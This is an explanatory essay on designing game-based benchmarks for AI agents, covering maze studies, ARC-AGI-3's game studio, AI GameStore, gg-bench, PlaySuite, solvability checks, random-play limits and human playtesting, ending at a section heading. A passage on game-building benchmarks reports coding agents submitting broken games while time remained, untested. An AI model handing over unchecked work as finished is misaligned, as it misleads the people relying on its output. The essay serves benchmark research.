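When two hand-built games differ in many ways, it's hard to tell why an agent wins one and loses the other. Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, tried to solve this problem with mazes defined by a set of parameters. The agent knows the goal and the six available actions, which include turning, moving forward and "toggle", but not what any object does. The designer can add or remove four kinds of complication while keeping the graphics, controls and scoring the same:

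- keys and doors, which models probably know from their training data
- switches and gates, whose connection the agent has to discover
- chains, such as a gate whose switch is behind a locked door, which test whether the agent can work out the right order
- distractors, such as wrong keys and dead ends, which test whether it can recover from a wasted trip

The researchers designed some of the mazes by hand and had a language model generate others, rather than using a seeded algorithm. They checked all 214 with software. One check flags any mechanism the player can win without, so it would catch the unnecessary keys in the small maze game.

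A search program calculates d, the smallest number of actions needed to reach the goal from a given state. An attempt that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T then gets a progress score of

p = 1 − d(s_T) / d(s₀).

If a maze takes 40 actions to solve and the agent stops when it still needs 30, the agent's progress is 0.25. Picking up the right key raises the score because fewer actions remain, but moving next to a goal behind a closed gate may not raise it.

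Before the main test, Guruprasad and colleagues tried 12 ways of presenting the task on 15 other mazes, in 540 attempts by three models. With the basic setup, the models solved 27 out of 45. Explaining how every mechanism worked didn't help, and they solved 25. Removing the text description of the current state, which left only images, cut the number to 5. The researchers chose images only for the main test because they wanted the models to work out the effects of their actions by comparing pictures.

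In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B each tried the same 50 mazes. Six of the 150 attempts succeeded, and 45 mazes went unsolved. None of the 105 attempts at mazes with a switch and a gate reached the goal. In 38 of them, the agent stood on a working switch and only needed to toggle it. The models used "toggle" 132 times. It opened a door 15 times, flipped a switch twice and did nothing the other 115 times.

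The models also failed in different ways, which a score of zero would not show. Claude kept walking into walls, Kimi went back over cells it had already visited, and Qwen turned on the spot without reaching new cells.

Guruprasad and colleagues conclude that the models failed to discover what switches do, since a switch and a door each need only one toggle. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate discovery from perception. A key has the same colour as its door, whereas a switch is just a circle on a tile, so the models may not have recognised it as usable. The researchers never tested image-only input with an explanation of the rules, which would have shown whether the models still failed once they knew what a switch was for. They acknowledge that they tested only one unfamiliar mechanism. The study also had no human baseline, so it's unknown whether untrained people would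 find these mazes easy.

The study also shows that the apparent cause of difficulty depends on which levels a designer includes. Across all the mazes, the length of the shortest solution explained 17% of the variation in progress, and the number of gates explained 12%. Among mazes that need at most 45 actions, length explained only 1% and gates 26%. The models fail very long mazes whatever mechanisms they contain, so those mazes reveal little about individual mechanisms.

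### How generators go wrong

Unwinnable levels do more harm in a benchmark than in training, where an agent can lose one and move on to millions of others. If 1% of levels are unwinnable and each environment has six levels that the player must win in order, about 6% of environments are impossible to finish. Designers can avoid this by having a solver check each level before release.

Difficulty is harder to control, because a generator's settings affect it only on average. Procgen has an easy and a hard setting, but levels within each vary widely in difficulty. For each of eight games, Cobbe and colleagues chose one especially difficult level. An agent trained only on that level still scored an average of zero after 200 million steps. If two players get different random levels, one may get easier ones, and with only a few levels each, this can decide which one scores higher.

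Giving everyone the same seeds removes this kind of luck. In Procgen, the same seed and the same actions always lead to the same result, so any difference between two players comes from what they did. In MiniHack, chance can still affect the result, because fights and some other events in NetHack are partly random even when the starting position is the same.

A generator can also produce thousands of levels that all pose the same problem, as in the small maze game. Varying the layouts more doesn't change this, but adding a dependency can, such as a switch that the player has to use before reaching the key.

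Finally, agents can learn patterns in the generated levels. Because the coin in CoinRun is always on the far right, an agent can win by running right and avoiding obstacles, without learning that the coin is the goal. In two other Procgen games, CaveFlyer and Jumper, the generator normally removes paths that don't lead to the goal, so the agent has little need to remember where it has been. Cobbe and colleagues also provide versions with larger worlds that keep these paths, and report that they are much harder.

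Testing on new seeds doesn't reveal such shortcuts, because they work equally well there. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2018 study by Justesen and colleagues, in which agents' success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generators had made their training levels. Designers who train agents on generated levels should therefore also test them on some hand-designed levels.

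## Producing whole games

Benchmark builders who need new games, not just new levels, can have people design them, have a language model write them, or collect existing games. The methods differ in how much work each game takes and in what tends to go wrong.

### A studio for hand-made games

The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio for ARC-AGI-3. A lead developer defined the production process and reviewed it, individual developers built the environments, and an engineer wrote tools to automate parts of the job. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, each environment went through four stages:

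1. **Specification:** the developer describes the concept, and the team reviews it before anyone writes code, when a design flaw is still cheap to fix.
2. **Internal:** the developer builds a prototype and tries it out on colleagues.
3. **External:** members of the public play it, which shows whether it meets the foundation's standard for human performance.
4. **Done:** the environment is ready to go into one of the benchmark's sets.

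Before an environment could move on, it also had to pass automatic checks, which could show whether a recent change had broken anything.

The studio produced the most when each developer had three or four environments in progress at different stages, because ideas, code, playtests and revisions move at different speeds. The foundation had first expected each developer to finish one environment before starting the next.

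The team also began with Unity, a commercial game engine (the software that runs a game's graphics, physics and input). Unity was too heavy and slow for such frequent revisions, so the team wrote its own engine in Python, with a minimum speed of 1,000 frames per second. That speed makes machine testing practical. Some of the foundation's random-play tests run for a million steps, which at one frame per step takes about 17 minutes at 1,000 frames per second, but more than four and a half hours at 60.

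Coming up with ideas was often harder than writing the code, which is understandable given the benchmark's limits on prior knowledge and its requirement that games be novel. Each finished environment ruled out some ideas for the next. A tool that only wrote code faster might not have sped up the studio much. Surge AI, a data company, helped brainstorm early concepts.

The usual defects in these hand-made games were unclear mechanics and unintended jumps in difficulty. When too few people finished an environment, the team sent it back to its developer. The team looked at how many players completed each level to find where they dropped out, then watched replays to see where they got stuck. Test sessions took place three times a week, compared with every two to three months for ARC-AGI-2, so developers got results quickly.

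People tested 414 candidate environments, and 135 ended up in the benchmark. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models through their makers' interfaces, and 55 are fully private and used for the foundation's competition.

The foundation doesn't break down why the other 279 candidates were left out, or explain whether a reworked environment counted as a new candidate. Some may have been too hard for people, but others may have been too similar to one another, too easy to win at random, or not needed. The recorded attempts average only seven per candidate, although the foundation reports that ten people tried each environment. Some candidates may never have had a full test, but very short plays, which the foundation didn't count as attempts, could also explain part of the gap.

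The foundation thanks 17 developers by name, about one for every eight finished environments, but doesn't report how many hours they worked or what the games cost.

### A language model with people correcting it

AI GameStore starts from games that many people already enjoy. Ying and colleagues want to test models on games that people designed for other people, but they couldn't use the originals. Copyright prevents it, the games run on different platforms with different controls, and real-time games are too fast for current models. So they had a language model write simplified versions.

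To find suitable games, they took the App Store's top 100 in each of five categories (action, adventure, casual, puzzle and board) in each of 15 countries, for a total of 7,500 entries. The same game can appear in several countries' charts, so the number of different games was probably much smaller. They also added the top 500 independent games on Steam.

Games needed at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5 to be considered. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored how suitable each one was for conversion. A suitable game had to make sense within a few minutes of play, work in JavaScript, have a measurable result and not depend on specialised knowledge, as poker does. These filters left 100 games.

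Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a version of each game from its description, following a common specification:

- The game is written in JavaScript and runs in a web browser.
- The player uses only the keyboard.
- The game can pause and resume.
- The score goes up as the player makes progress.
- There are several levels of increasing difficulty.
- Players have enough lives to learn from their mistakes, and can reset the game at any time.

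Under the keyboard rule, a model chooses from a short list of keys at each step rather than describing the path of a cursor. The rule also changes some of the games. In the adaptation of Angry Birds, for instance, players aim with keys instead of dragging a slingshot with a finger as they do in the original.

In the first, automatic round of corrections, a language model read the game's code, wrote scripts that simulated different actions, and fixed bugs until the game passed every test. Such tests can catch crashes and controls that don't respond. But a script based on the code might confirm that a jump works as programmed without revealing that a gap is too wide to clear.

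Then a person played the game and typed comments about what was wrong or missing. When they pressed a button, the model revised the code and the game reloaded. This continued until the person was satisfied, which took an average of 4.7 rounds of about two minutes each. Ying and colleagues report a total of about 30 minutes per game, but they describe this once as the time to produce a game and elsewhere as the time for human refinement alone. At that rate, 100 games take about 50 hours. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it's unclear how long hired reviewers would need, but they expect one trained reviewer could process hundreds of candidates a month.

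They also checked whether the adaptations resemble their sources. They recruited 25 people online, who played an adaptation for two minutes and then watched two 30-second clips, one from the source game and one from a randomly chosen other game. The participants rated how similar each clip was to the game they had played, from 0 to 100:

| Similarity | Source game | Other game |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 79.7 | 11.5 |
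| Mechanics | 85.6 | 16.8 |
| Mental skills required | 80.6 | 29.9 |

The adaptations are clearly recognisable. But the check covered only the ten public games, and a random other game is a weak comparison, since even a crude copy of Angry Birds looks more like Angry Birds than like a card game. A short clip also can't show whether the later levels are similar or equally difficult.

A bigger limitation is that most of these games have few hidden rules to work out. Three of the researchers rated every game from 0 to 5 on seven mental demands. Working out hidden rules through play averaged only 0.52 and was the main demand in just three games, compared with 39 for timing and coordination. The models also receive a description of the game with every prompt. AI GameStore therefore mostly tests how well a player applies rules that are easy to pick up. This probably results from the sourcing, because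 a casual game is unlikely to top the charts if new players can't understand it.

The same correction tool can add less familiar rules. In a trial, two undergraduates played 30 of the games and proposed a new variant of each. In one original game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat moves along a single platform. In the variant, the cat can chase the mouse anywhere but sees only what is in its line of sight, so the player has to think about what the cat knows. Ying and colleagues didn't use these variants in their evaluation.

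### Letting the model invent the games

*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to invent the games as well as program them. Its benchmark, gg-bench, consists of two-player, turn-based, text-based games. OpenAI's o1 wrote 1,000 rulebooks, then wrote the code for each game, including a function that lists the legal moves, and an explanation of what each move does. This cost $1,162 in total.

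In one of the games, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming whole numbers from 1 to 25. Claiming a prime number adds its value to the player's score. Claiming a composite number does too, but it also adds the sum of its factors to the opponent's score.

A two-player game needs an opponent, so the researchers trained one for each game. An agent played against earlier versions of itself for a million steps, and they saved four versions along the way. They used a series of filters to remove:

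- games with impractically many possible moves, such as word games
- programs that didn't start, or that crashed when random players made legal moves
- games that lasted more than 100 moves or an hour and a half in a trial, often because the code checked for a win incorrectly
- games in which no saved version of the agent won more than 80% of its matches against another version

The last filter was meant to ensure that a good player could beat the opponent. The losing version in the most one-sided pairing became the opponent for the language models. Of the 1,000 games, 126 passed every filter.

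Each pair of versions played only six matches, however, so a game could pass by luck. In a game of pure chance without draws, one of the two players wins at least five out of six matches 22% of the time. Four versions make six pairs, so if their results are independent, a game of pure chance would pass about 77% of the time.

The models' results suggest that luck doesn't dominate the benchmark as a whole, because they would have won about half their matches in games of pure chance. Models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o, won 7% to 10%, and reasoning models won 31% to 36%. The best result came from o1, which had written the games. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

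gg-bench gives models the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves on every turn, so it tests strategy rather than the discovery of rules. It has no human baseline. Trained agents beat the opponents, but they had practised for hundreds of thousands of steps, so their success is not evidence that an untrained person could win.

The filters also changed the mix of games. Number games rose from 20.3% to 36.7% of the total, while combat games fell from 31.1% to 9.4%. Verma and colleagues think number games are easier to program, and that combat games have winning conditions that are harder to describe and code. Such filters favour games that a model can program correctly, which aren't necessarily the games a benchmark needs.

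The researchers checked ten of the 126 games by hand, and the code matched the rules in all ten. But one program had a limitation. In that game, players divide a number by its prime factors, and the program used a fixed list of primes up to 50, so it could fail if the starting number was too large. The check makes widespread errors unlikely but doesn't rule out occasional ones. If a quarter of the games were faulty, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time.

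### Collecting games that already exist

*A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) presents PlaySuite, a benchmark made entirely of existing open-source games. Of its 5,734 games, 5,630 come from itch.io, a site where independent developers publish their work, and 104 come from PyWeek, a game programming contest.

The candidates for the benchmark were about 1.7 million games from itch.io and 1,460 from PyWeek, and only those with a community rating above 3 out of 5 were kept. The itch.io games also had to have at least five ratings, be free and finished, accept a keyboard or mouse, and run on Linux or in a browser. Running thousands of strangers' programs is a security risk, so software scored each download for suspicious features and the games ran without network access. About 17,500 games launched, and the benchmark uses about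 a third of them.

Varghese and colleagues excluded games for technical reasons even though some might have worked well for people. Most of the PyWeek games they dropped needed an obsolete version of Python, used a different programming library or had broken files. From itch.io, they excluded 225 games because the harness couldn't pause them reliably and 72 because dragging was the only listed control. They also excluded 25 that needed several players and 18 that weren't interactive games.

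A collection this large is far more varied than anything a small team could make, but its builders give up a lot of control over the games. The games have no common scoring system, so a second AI model has to watch videos of the play and judge how far the agent got. The keys also differ from game to game. If the developer has documented them, the prompt includes the instructions. Otherwise the agent has to find out which keys work, and if it never does, it may fail without facing the game's actual problem.

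The researchers also run the games unmodified. PyWeek's licence allows people to redistribute entries only in their original form, so the researchers can't fix a bug, skip a long introduction or add a tutorial level. Each run of an itch.io game lasts five minutes of game time, which may cover only the opening of a long game.

The researchers also can't choose an even mix of games without discarding many of them. Adventure games, a category that includes visual novels and interactive fiction, make up 39% of the itch.io collection. Because the games and their descriptions are public, the researchers can't rule out that models were trained on them, although they expect detailed walkthroughs to be rarer than for famous games.

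### How reliably agents build working games

gg-bench's filters removed a large share of games, possibly because of the limits of an older model. Newer tests measure how well coding agents can build a game from a written description without human help.

*GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 140 such descriptions and up to two hours for each. They had to build a complete two-dimensional game in Godot, a free game engine, and submit recorded inputs to demonstrate it. Software replayed the inputs, and an AI judge scored the resulting video. Most of the stronger agents' games launched, but the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 41.5 out of 100. It got 55.3 for mechanics, 39.5 for depth of content and 36.9 for art and presentation.

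The overall score probably understates how useful these agents would be for making an abstract puzzle benchmark. Content and art account for 70% of the score, and abstract puzzles need little art. Appearance can also lower the marks for mechanics. In a published example, a mechanic that works perfectly gets at most half marks if the game shows it with plain shapes. An ARC-AGI-3 environment might lose marks for the same reason.

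The test is lenient in other ways. The agent chooses what to demonstrate, the judge sees at most 20 seconds of each demonstration, and a demonstration can start from a prepared position. A good score therefore doesn't show that anyone can play the game from beginning to end.

In *From Code to Playable Systems*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour to build each of 50 games, ten on each of five game engines, from a detailed design document. An automatic evaluator that the agents couldn't see then tried to play each game through with its ordinary controls. It reached the ending in only 16% of 1,050 runs by seven combinations of models and harnesses. Most projects loaded and ran properly, but they usually earned less than half the points for gameplay. GPT-6 Astra scored 70.1 out of 90 for function on Unity but only 49.8 on Godot.

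The tasks were feasible. Engineers working with coding agents also built each game, and their versions averaged 96.4 out of 100 on the full scale, which includes presentation. Each game took them 6 to 14 hours of human work, while the agents had one hour. But nine out of ten agent runs finished before the hour was up, so the time limit doesn't explain most of the failures. The agents generally submitted broken games when they could have kept testing.

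Better testing helps agents produce games that work better. Dong and colleagues wrote instructions and small programs that make an agent turn each requirement into a check, play the game to test it, and repeat the affected checks after every repair. On difficult games, this raised three models' scores for function by 14 to 24 points out of 90. Some of the work that human correctors do can therefore be automated.

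Even working code may not make a good game. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build 108 larger browser games from scratch. Typical builds took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours. The best of four agents scored 64.7 out of 100 in tests of the game logic. Two others, using Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, tied on those tests, but when people compared the games without knowing which agent had made each one, GPT-6 Astra's preference score was more than twice Kimi K3's.

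Players of a benchmark's games have to see what their actions change, though the games don't have to be especially enjoyable. The code tests by Bai and colleagues don't check the screen, so a game could pass them without showing the feedback that a player needs to work out the rules.

In all three studies, agents had to build games richer than a line of text or a grid of coloured cells, so they would probably fail less often at building games that simple.

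### For and against full automation

The benchmarks differ greatly in how much human work goes into each game:

| Benchmark | Starting pool | Games used | Human work on the games | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 414 candidates | 135 | Design, programming, review and repeated playtests | Unclear mechanics, jumps in difficulty |
| AI GameStore | 8,000 chart entries | 100 | About half an hour of correction per game | Bugs, few hidden rules |
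| gg-bench | 1,000 generated games | 126 | A check of ten games | Crashes, endless games, too many number games |
| PlaySuite | 1.7 million listings | 5,734 | Selection but no repairs | No common score or controls |

The main advantage of leaving people out is that new games are cheap. Each gg-bench game that passed the filters cost about $9 to generate, not counting the training of opponents. If the games leak or become too easy, the builders can generate more. Verma and colleagues argue that this could make the benchmark "future-proof", because stronger models will write better games. When they used the older model GPT-4o, only 10 of 1,000 games passed the filters, and eight of those were nearly identical versions of tic-tac-toe. With o1, 126 passed, and they were much more varied. This is good evidence that a better model writes more usable games, but the comparison didn't measure whether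 those games were also harder to play.

A benchmark can rank models fairly well with relatively few games. Varghese and colleagues ranked 14 models on all their itch.io games, then checked how well random samples reproduced the ranking. The typical rank correlation was 0.85 with 50 games and 0.94 with 200 (1 would be a perfect match). Larger samples helped mainly to separate models that were almost equally good. A sample of 200 games identified the top model 56% of the time, compared with 88% for 2,000 games.

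Freshness also has limits, because new games from the same process may resemble the old ones. A model's developer can generate similar tasks, have the model solve them, check the answers and train it on the successful attempts. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. Verma and colleagues have published their generation code, so developers could use it to make training games similar to any future test. The foundation tries to prevent this by making ARC-AGI-3's private environments different in kind from the public ones. That requires new ideas, which its studio found harder to produce than code.

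Ying and colleagues keep people involved because they worry that fully automatic games may be unplayable, lack meaningful structure or have little to do with what people actually do. Starting from popular games reduces the last two risks. But players tend to grasp the rules of popular games quickly, which makes these games less suitable for a benchmark about discovering rules. Such a benchmark may be worth making less relevant to ordinary human games, as long as untrained people can still work out how to win.

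Testing whether untrained people can solve a game takes human time, however the game was made. ARC-AGI-3's test players spent 428 hours on 414 candidate games, or about an hour per candidate. The participants in AI GameStore's main experiment spent about 21 minutes on each game. Half an hour of correcting a game is moderate by comparison, and automating the correction would save only part of the human labour in a benchmark with a human baseline. Full automation saves the most labour in benchmarks like gg-bench, which don't compare models with people.

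## Checking by machine that a level works and can be won

Software can test a level before any person spends time on it. It makes sense to run the cheapest checks first, because a level that crashes isn't worth searching for a solution:

1. Does the game load?
2. Does it keep running, whatever the player does?
3. Does any sequence of actions win the level?
4. How often does random play win?
5. Does a recorded win still work when software plays it back?

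The ARC Prize Foundation first confirms that each environment loads and starts in the software that runs all its games. A program then plays at random for 1,000,000 steps across all the levels. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, runs of this length can expose crashes, invalid frames and faults that appear only after a rare sequence of actions. An agent may well try a sequence that no sensible person would. But random play can't find bugs in parts of a game it never reaches, so scripts based on the game's code, like those in AI GameStore's automatic tests, are a useful addition.

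### Three ways to show that a win exists

The most direct method is to search outward from the starting position. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes such a search for Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A state is the player's cell and the cells that hold boxes. The program tries all four moves from the starting state, then all four from each new state, and so on until the boxes cover the targets. This is called breadth-first search, and the first solution it finds is one of the shortest.

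If the program runs out of new states without finding a win, the level is unwinnable. But a level may have too many states to search them all. Four boxes and a player fit on 20 floor cells in 77,520 ways, while eight boxes and a player fit on 40 cells in about 2.5 billion. The researchers therefore cap the number of states and discard any level the program hasn't solved when it reaches the cap. Every level they keep has a known solution, but they probably discard some of the hardest winnable ones.

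Earle and colleagues stopped their searches of PuzzleScript games at a million states. Breadth-first search struggled with games like Not Snake, where the player flips cells between two colours, so a 5 by 5 board has about 34 million possible colourings.

A search can also give the wrong answer if it leaves out a rule. In Lode Runner, a platform game, the player collects gold and can dig through the floor. *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (2026) used a quick checker that ignores digging, which rated only 22.67% of the game's original levels as playable. The checker also ignores moving enemies and dead ends, so it could approve a level that nobody can win. Searching with the game's own code avoids this problem.

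The second method starts from a solved position and plays backwards. In Sokoban, the boxes start on their targets and the program pulls them away instead of pushing them. Every position reached this way can be solved, as *Procedural Generation of Initial States of Sokoban* (Bento, Pereira and Lelis, 2019) points out. Most Sokoban positions cannot be solved, and it can be very hard to tell whether a given one can. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used reverse play to make training levels. A random walk first carved corridors out of a solid block, and the program then played backwards until it ran out of new positions or reached a limit.

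Bento and colleagues also steered the backward search towards difficult positions, such as those where the player has to push a box away from a target before bringing it back. The resulting positions were harder for a specialised solver than those designed by human experts.

Playing backwards works only if the program can reverse every action. A push is easily reversed by a pull, but in Sokoban Match 3, one of the PuzzleScript games, three crates in a row disappear. A program working backwards would have to decide when and where to bring three crates back, and a mistake in the reversed rules would remove the guarantee that the level can be won.

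In the third method, the developer wins the level and saves the actions. This works even when there are too many states to search or the rules are hard to reverse. But someone has to record each solution, which is practical for 135 hand-built environments but not for millions of generated levels. If the developer later moves a wall, the old recording may fail even though the level can still be won, and the developer then has to record a new one.

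### Generating a level together with its solution

A generator can also produce the solution along with the level. Smith and Mateas (2011), in *Answer Set Programming for Procedural Content Generation*, proposed describing which levels are valid and having a general-purpose solver construct them. For a maze, the designer specifies where walls may go and requires a path from start to finish. The solver builds the maze wall by wall. If the first few walls enclose the start, it rejects every maze that contains those walls without completing any. A program that generates whole mazes and then tests them would have to reject each one separately.

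*Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus* (2025) used the same approach with a generator called Sturgeon, which creates each level together with a complete playthrough that solves it. Sturgeon can also make levels whose goal is deliberately unreachable. Builders could use these levels to test their own checkers, since a checker is faulty if it reports that one of them can be won.

A level with a valid solution may also have an unintended one. *Quantifying over Play* (Smith, Butler and Popović, 2013) describes this problem in Refraction, a game about fractions in which players split and combine laser beams to give each target the right amount of power. One level was supposed to make players add 1/12 and 1/12. The designer included two beams of 1/6 to catch players who add the denominators as well as the numerators. But 1/6 equals 2/12, so players could send one of those beams straight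 to the target without adding anything.

To rule this out, the solver has to find a puzzle p and a solution s such that s solves p, and such that every possible solution t uses the intended concept:

Solves(s, p), and for every t, if Solves(t, p) then Concept(t, p).

The second condition is much harder to check because it covers every way of playing the puzzle. It matters for benchmarks too, because checking only that a level can be won would miss flaws like the unneeded keys in the small maze game.

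### Mapping the states of an ARC-AGI-3 level

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's software builds a graph of the states a player can reach. It begins at the start of a level, tries every available action, and adds each resulting state as a node and each action as a link. It identifies a state by both the visible frame and the game's hidden variables. When two routes lead to the same state, the software uses a single node for that state.

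Merging greatly reduces the work. Four actions give about 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 moves, but if the actions only move a character across an open floor, those sequences can reach at most 841 cells.

Counters reduce the saving, because being in a cell with two lives left is a different state from being there with one. In the graph of ls20's first level, states repeat three times because the player has three lives. A step counter can multiply the number of states much more.

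The software stops when it has explored everything or reached a limit on steps, time, nodes or links. It records whether the graph is complete, how deep it goes and whether it contains loops.

The graph also gives the probability that random play wins. Let W(s) be the chance of winning from state s when the player chooses each of the k available actions equally often. Then

W(s) = (1/k) × the sum of W(T(s, a)) over all actions a,

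where T(s, a) is the state that follows action a. W is 1 for a completed level and 0 when the game is over. Solving these equations for the starting state gives the exact chance of a lucky win. If the graph is incomplete, a builder can still put bounds on this chance by first counting every unexplored branch as a loss and then counting each one as a win.

### How likely is a lucky win?

The foundation's rule is that random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Suppose a level offers four actions, only one is correct at each turn, and any mistake ends the try. Random play would win a six-move level about once in 4,096 tries, which is too often, but a seven-move level only about once in 16,384, which meets the rule.

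Few real levels are this strict. If the player has three lives, each starting from the beginning, the chance of winning the seven-move level rises to about 1 in 5,460, and the level no longer passes the rule. Alternative routes help a random player even more. If the goal is four cells to the right and three down across an open floor, 35 different sequences of seven moves reach it, so the chance of getting there in seven moves is 1 in 468.

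In many levels, a mistake doesn't end the attempt. The table shows the average number of random actions needed to win the level that requires seven correct moves, with no step limit.

| Effect of the three wrong actions | Average number of actions to win |
|---|---|
| All three do nothing | 28 |
| One moves the player back a step, the others do nothing | 112 |
| All three send the player back to the start | 21,844 |

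If wrong actions do nothing and the level allows 28 steps, random play wins 57% of the time. In the second row's loops, the player steps back and forth, wasting actions without losing the level. A designer can't estimate the risk of a lucky win from the solution's length alone.

The foundation also runs two long tests of random play. The first lasts up to 50,000 steps and is meant to find levels that a player can win by accident. The second lasts 1,000,000 steps, and random play must not beat any level after the first one in an environment.

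The longer test is stricter when each try takes fewer steps, because a million steps then include more tries. In the last row of the table, a random player would win about 46 times in a million steps, although each try has only a 1 in 16,384 chance. If each try lasts 100 steps, a million steps make 10,000 tries, and a level that random play wins once in 10,000 tries would pass the test 37% of the time. Random runs alone are therefore weak evidence that such a level meets the foundation's rule. The graph can give a more reliable answer.

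For ls20's first level, the graph gives a chance of exactly 1 in 355 of winning by luck. That is 28 times the limit, but the foundation allows a higher chance on these tutorial levels. A player who gets lucky there still has to win the harder levels, which count for more in the final score.

This allowance is hard to reconcile with the shorter random test, which *ARC-AGI-3* says applies to every level. If each try at ls20's first level lasts 100 steps, random play has about a 76% chance of winning at least once in 50,000 steps. Presumably the foundation tolerates such wins in tutorials.

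### Playing back a recorded win

For the last check, software repeats the actions from a recording and confirms that they still lead to the same result. The foundation does this with recordings of both wins and losses. Replaying a loss can reveal, for example, that a change has stopped the game from ending when the player runs out of lives.

Researchers also need exact replay to reliably reproduce an agent's run and find out where it went wrong. Without it, a bug that appeared once may be impossible to find again.

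Randomness is the usual obstacle to replaying a solution. When Earle and colleagues replayed solutions in their new version of the PuzzleScript engine, most of the mismatches in solutions and final states came from randomness in the games. A builder can prevent this by saving the random seed with the actions, if all the game's random choices depend on that seed.

### What the 2025 preview competition showed

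A program that learns from its mistakes can win a level that passes a random-play test, even without understanding the game. In the seven-move level where every wrong action sends the player back to the start, random play needs 21,844 actions on average, but an agent that remembers what it has tried needs at most 91. It tests up to three wrong actions at each position, and after each restart it repeats the moves it already knows to be right.

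The ARC-AGI-3 preview competition, which ran from 18 July to 19 August 2025, gave such methods a real test. Developers had three public games to work with, and the organisers tested eight of the 12 entries on three private ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* explains that teams competed to complete the most levels. The percentage score also depended on how few actions an agent used compared with people, so it could give a different order. These were the five entries that completed the most levels, with the fifth place shared:

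| Agent | Method | Levels | Score | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 12.58% | 255,964 |
| Blind Squirrel | Graph of frames, plus a learned guide | 13 | 6.71% | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Graph of frames | 12 | 3.64% | 278,158 |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play guided by rules | 11 | 2.24% | 39,881 |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 8.04% | 11,890 |

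Another agent, Play Zero, also completed five levels. The first four agents all used improved forms of random play. StochasticGoose kept training its neural network as it played and favoured the actions most likely to change the frame, but it still used about 14,000 actions per completed level. Blind Squirrel avoided actions that led in circles or changed nothing. Whenever it completed a level, it calculated how far each earlier state had been from the win and used these distances to train a model that ranked its next moves.

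*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes the third-placed agent, which used no learning. The agent divided each frame into areas of a single colour and clicked on those instead of on arbitrary cells, starting with those that looked most like buttons. It also kept a graph of the states it had seen and went to the nearest one with an untested action. It had to ignore the status bar to recognise states it had already visited, because the number of remaining steps shown there kept changing.

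Rudakov and colleagues then compared their agent with random play on all six preview games, allowing 4,000 actions per game. Random play completed nine levels and the agent completed 19. In longer runs of up to eight hours, the agent completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels. It had done worse in the official competition because of a bug. The agent never marked an action as tested if it caused a reset, so it could get stuck choosing the same action repeatedly.

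The comparison by Rudakov and colleagues shows that a better search method can win many levels that random play doesn't, with the same number of actions. But random play could already win some of the preview levels, as ARC Prize acknowledged, so the competition doesn't show that search can beat levels that have passed all of ARC-AGI-3's later checks.

Games with clicks are especially vulnerable. Suppose a level requires clicking three particular buttons in order, and each button covers 64 of the screen's 4,096 cells. A player clicking random cells gets all three right once in 262,144 tries, so the level passes the foundation's rule. But an agent that recognises ten objects on the screen and clicks one at random each time succeeds once in 1,000 tries.

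Builders could run a simple graph-searching agent alongside the random one and redesign the levels it wins too easily. They can also make games harder to search. Rudakov and colleagues' agent had too many states to search starting at level 3 of ls20 and level 6 of ft09. It also assumes that the frame shows everything relevant and that the game has no randomness. However, larger state spaces make it harder for the builder's own software to find a solution or calculate the chance of a lucky win.

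Agents still use some of these tricks. The second-placed entry in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) used a vision-language model, but it also stopped clicking on types of object that had never responded to a click. The winning entry, from the team behind StochasticGoose, had a language model write and run Python code. In its September report on GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize said that brute-force methods still have to explore much more than people do, while leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

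### Winnable by a program, but by a person?

People may find a level impossibly hard even after a builder has confirmed that it loads, has a solution and is unlikely to be won by random play. *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2020), which uses a solver to fix broken levels, acknowledges that a repaired level may be too difficult to play in practice.

The size of a search is a poor predictor of how hard people will find a level. In *What Determines Difficulty of Transport Puzzles?*, Jarušek and Pelánek (2011) collected solving times for 35 Sokoban puzzles, all with four boxes and mazes of similar size. The puzzles had between 3,000 and 36,000 states, few enough for a program to calculate the exact distance from every state to the solution. Median solving times ranged from 28 seconds for the easiest puzzle to 56 minutes for the hardest.

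The number of states did not correlate significantly with difficulty, and the length of the shortest solution correlated only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.41). A simulated player that mixed random moves with moves towards the goal predicted difficulty better (0.61), but still left much of the variation in difficulty unexplained.

Jarušek and Pelánek also tested people on puzzles that involve rewriting short strings of symbols. A program can list all the states of each puzzle almost instantly, since there are at most 120, but people took a median of five minutes to solve the hardest one. These participants had already learned the rules on practice puzzles. In ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench, people have to discover the rules as they play, while a search program that runs the game's code doesn't need to.

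## Running the human playtest

A search program can't show whether people can work out a game's rules, so people have to play it. Builders must decide whom to recruit, what to tell them, how to pay them, how long they may play and which attempts to count. They also need a way to get the results back to the game's designer.

### A test session for ARC-AGI-3

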